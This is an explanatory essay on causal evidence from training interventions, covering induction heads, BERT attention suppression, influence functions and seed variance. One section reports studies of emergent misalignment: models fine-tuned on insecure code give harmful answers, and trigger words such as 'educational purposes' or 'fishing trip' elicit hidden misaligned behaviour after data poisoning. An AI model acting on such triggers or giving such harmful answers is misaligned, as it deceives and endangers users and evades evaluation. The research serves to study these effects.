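The timing doesn't show what caused what. The heads may have produced the improvement, or a rougher ability may have come first and the heads developed later to refine it. Repetition in the training text may also have produced both separately, as air pressure produces both the barometer's reading and the storm. Ablating the heads in the finished model can't distinguish these possibilities, because it shows only that the model relies on the heads now, not how the improvement first arose.

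Olsson's team changed how induction heads form. An induction head normally needs an earlier layer to record which token came before each one. The researchers built this record into the attention calculation, so the circuit could form in one layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it sooner. This is good evidence that the circuit can produce the ability, although a model might also use the extra information about neighbouring tokens in other ways.

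### Suppressing a structure during training

Some of BERT's attention heads specialize in grammatical relations. When BERT predicts "nests" in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may attend to "ugly" and another to "builds". In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found that this pattern appears suddenly during training, and that soon afterwards BERT gets much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. But across runs with different seeds, the strength of the pattern did not correlate with the model's abilities.

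To test whether the pattern mattered, they added a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

total loss = loss from wrong predictions + λ × attention between grammatically related words

A positive λ suppresses the pattern and a negative one encourages it. The results below are averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. In the grammar test, the model chooses between two sentences, so guessing would score 50%.

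| Training | Loss from wrong predictions | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% |
| Pattern encouraged | 2.39 | 74% |
| Pattern suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Pattern suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is necessary for grammatical ability, but their figures support a weaker claim. Suppressing the pattern lowered the model's score by 7 points, with standard errors of 2 to 3 points, but left it well above chance, and encouraging the pattern didn't raise the score at all. The penalty may also break Woodward's condition M4. A word's grammatical relatives are often the best clues to what the word is, and the penalty makes those clues harder to use, whatever role the specialized heads play.

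Brief suppression slightly improved the predictions, though the advantage faded with longer training. After longer suppression, the pattern never rose suddenly, even after the researchers removed the penalty.

### Fixing part of the computation

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, controlled training more tightly. They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences that showed two handwritten characters with labels, then another example of one of the characters, which the network had to label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the network could succeed only by looking back at the labelled examples. For a long time the networks guessed between the two labels, and then they suddenly learned the task.

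The researchers identified three parts of the computation, which record the preceding token, match the new character to the earlier one, and copy the earlier character's label. They then "clamped" some of these parts, overwriting certain activations throughout training with the values the parts would produce if they already worked. When the network had only the matching or only the copying left to learn, it improved fairly smoothly. When it had two parts left to learn, it still plateaued and then improved suddenly.

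A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why. Let a, b and c measure how far each part has developed, from 0 to 1, and let the loss be ½(1 − abc)². Training then increases a at a rate proportional to

bc(1 − abc)

If all three are at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If the researcher clamps b and c at 1, the rate is 0.9, which is 90 times as high. Each part develops slowly until the others have developed, and then all three speed up together, so an ability can improve suddenly without a sudden cause.

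Clamping also explained why some changes to the data delayed learning. More kinds of character slowed the matching, and more labels slowed the copying.

Several induction heads formed in these networks. When the researchers switched off all but one of the second layer's heads throughout training, the network still learned the task, but later. The extra heads therefore help explain how fast the network learned, even though removing any one of them after training lowered accuracy by at most about 1%.

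### Learning with less copying

These experiments used small networks. Later ones have tested Olsson's broader hypothesis that induction heads drive many kinds of in-context learning. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a billion weights after removing much of the incentive to copy. They left out of the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, 31.7% of the training text. They also trained a control model with the same number of tokens left out at random. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model could continue a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time and the control 93.5%, but the model with less incentive to copy did so only 13.3% of the time.

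They then tested tasks in which copying isn't enough, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". Over 34 tasks, the model with less incentive to copy averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. When the examples in the prompt never included the right answer, the model with less incentive to copy averaged 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. Both models acquired the ability at about the same time, so this kind of in-context learning doesn't seem to need the sudden formation of induction heads. But the suppression was incomplete, and accuracy was low on many of the tasks.

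Part of the original correlation came from how researchers measured in-context learning. They compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th, and this comparison mostly measured copying. Şahin and colleagues found that the sudden improvement on this measure disappears if one leaves out tokens the model could have copied.

Strengthening the heads doesn't reliably help either. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short repeated sequences into the training text. This made induction heads more active but didn't consistently improve performance on tasks with a few examples in the prompt. There is also some evidence that causation runs the other way, with training producing fewer induction heads when another part of the model does the copying. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), models with a built-in copying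 component copied better than ordinary ones but developed far fewer induction heads, 4 instead of 13 to 15 in one test.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

Changing a model's behavior by fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, takes less computation than retraining it from scratch. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a harmful-answer rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's team chose afterwards for their interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the safer estimate of how common the effect was.

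Betley's team compared this model with others that they had fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither kind of training had the effect. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) repeated the comparison with secure code on four models, using the eight questions and a scale on which 100 is fully aligned.

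| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Qwen3 lost 32.1 points after training on insecure code and 11.0 after training on secure code. If the two data sets are otherwise alike, the security flaws account for the 21.1-point difference, because factors the two trainings share, such as the subject and the amount of training, cannot explain it.

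It leaves open why the flaws matter. The model might be responding to the code itself, or to what the code suggests about an assistant who would hand it over without a warning. The teaching examples help because they keep the insecure code and change the request. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on these examples learned to write insecure code about as often as the others do, but did not learn the general misbehaviour. This suggests that the lack of a good reason for the code matters.

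But a new request also introduces new words, which can later act as triggers. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1, trained on the teaching examples, showed significant misalignment when the prompt contained cues from that training, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. The legitimate reason may therefore have restricted the misbehaviour to certain prompts instead of preventing the model from learning it.

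In a clearer case, the same researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish. Every fish recipe contained poison, and all the others were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the remark "I feel bored on a road trip" was changed to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A fixed list of questions covers only a few possible triggers, so getting no misaligned answers to it is weak evidence about what the model learned.

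The contrast with the teaching examples is also absent from some experiments. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the rate of misaligned answers ranged from 1.75% to 5.25% after training on insecure code, and from 4.5% to 8% after training on the teaching version. The uncertainty on each figure is large, but these results show no sign that the legitimate reason reduced misalignment.

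The amount of training also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein found that one large model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had learned at least 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40, before they could detect any misalignment. Learning to write insecure code was evidently not enough to cause the broader misalignment.

### Estimating the influence of single examples

Comparing whole data sets doesn't show which examples caused a behaviour. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines an example's influence as how much a chosen behaviour changes when the example is given more or less weight in training. Since retraining without each example in turn is rarely practical, researchers often estimate this change.

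Influence functions calculate how the trained model would change if an example counted very slightly more or less, then extrapolate linearly to estimate the effect of removing it. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, which training sets to the average of the data. If the data are 2, 4 and 9, then θ = 5. Giving the 9 a little extra weight ε moves θ by about (9 − 5)ε = 4ε. Each example has a weight of 1/3, so removing the 9 means setting ε to −1/3, and the estimated change is −1.33. The real change is −2, because the average of 2 and 4 is 3. With 1,000 examples, the estimate would differ from the real change by only 0.1%.

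The calculation is harder for neural networks. It has to account for how the loss curves around the current weights, and *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that this step is often numerically unstable. Retraining may also end at quite different weights, which a small adjustment to the old ones can't predict. A more accurate approach is to train on many different subsets of the data and work out each example's influence from the results, but the same paper says this typically takes tens of thousands of training runs.

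Checking the estimates is difficult too. *RL-IF* (2026), which studies agents that learn from rewards, reports that removing one record often barely changes the agent's behaviour, while repeated training runs differ considerably. Researchers therefore test many examples at once. They pick random subsets of the data, add up the estimated influences in each, retrain the model on each subset, and measure how well the sums correlate with the results. This measure is called the linear datamodelling score, and *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) gives its definition.

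A high score is weaker evidence than it may appear. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling every estimate would leave the score unchanged. Adding up the influences also assumes that each example's effect doesn't depend on the others. If a training set contains two copies of a document, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both changes a lot.

Recent tests give mixed results. *RL-IF*'s own method predicted the results of retraining two simulated robots substantially better than an older method or random scores. On artificial data, *Integrated Influence* (2025) found that influence functions matched its new method when there was little noise but did worse when there was a lot. For language models, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that a standard text search, which looks for documents that share words with the output, beats gradient-based methods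 on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. The estimates are probably best used to choose which examples to remove in a real retraining experiment.

### Seeds and cost

The weights depend on the seed as well as the data, so the seed alone can make two runs differ. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models with two seeds each. Two models became misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. For Llama-3.1-70B, fine-tuning on insecure code had a clear effect with one seed and no statistically detectable effect with the other.

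Suppose that the rate of harmful answers varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and that a change to the data really raises the rate by 2. If a researcher compares one run of each kind, the difference has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points, and will point the wrong way roughly a third of the time. With n runs of each kind, the standard error is

3 × √(2/n)

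To reduce it to 1 point, she needs 18 runs of each kind, or 36 in all.

Training 36 large models from scratch is impractical, though 36 short fine-tuning runs may be feasible. Şahin and colleagues trained on 41.7 billion tokens, used a single seed for their main results, and added two runs on different hardware. They stopped their random control after 5,000 of 19,900 steps because they lacked the computing power to continue. Because of such limits, experiments that intervene on training from the start tend to use small models, and much of the evidence about larger ones comes from fine-tuning.

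Averaging over seeds shows how a kind of data tends to affect models of a certain design, but it doesn't explain why one particular model behaves as it does. That would require repeating the model's training with the same seed and changing only the data in question. A developer with complete records and enough computing power could attempt this, but an outsider with only the finished weights could not.
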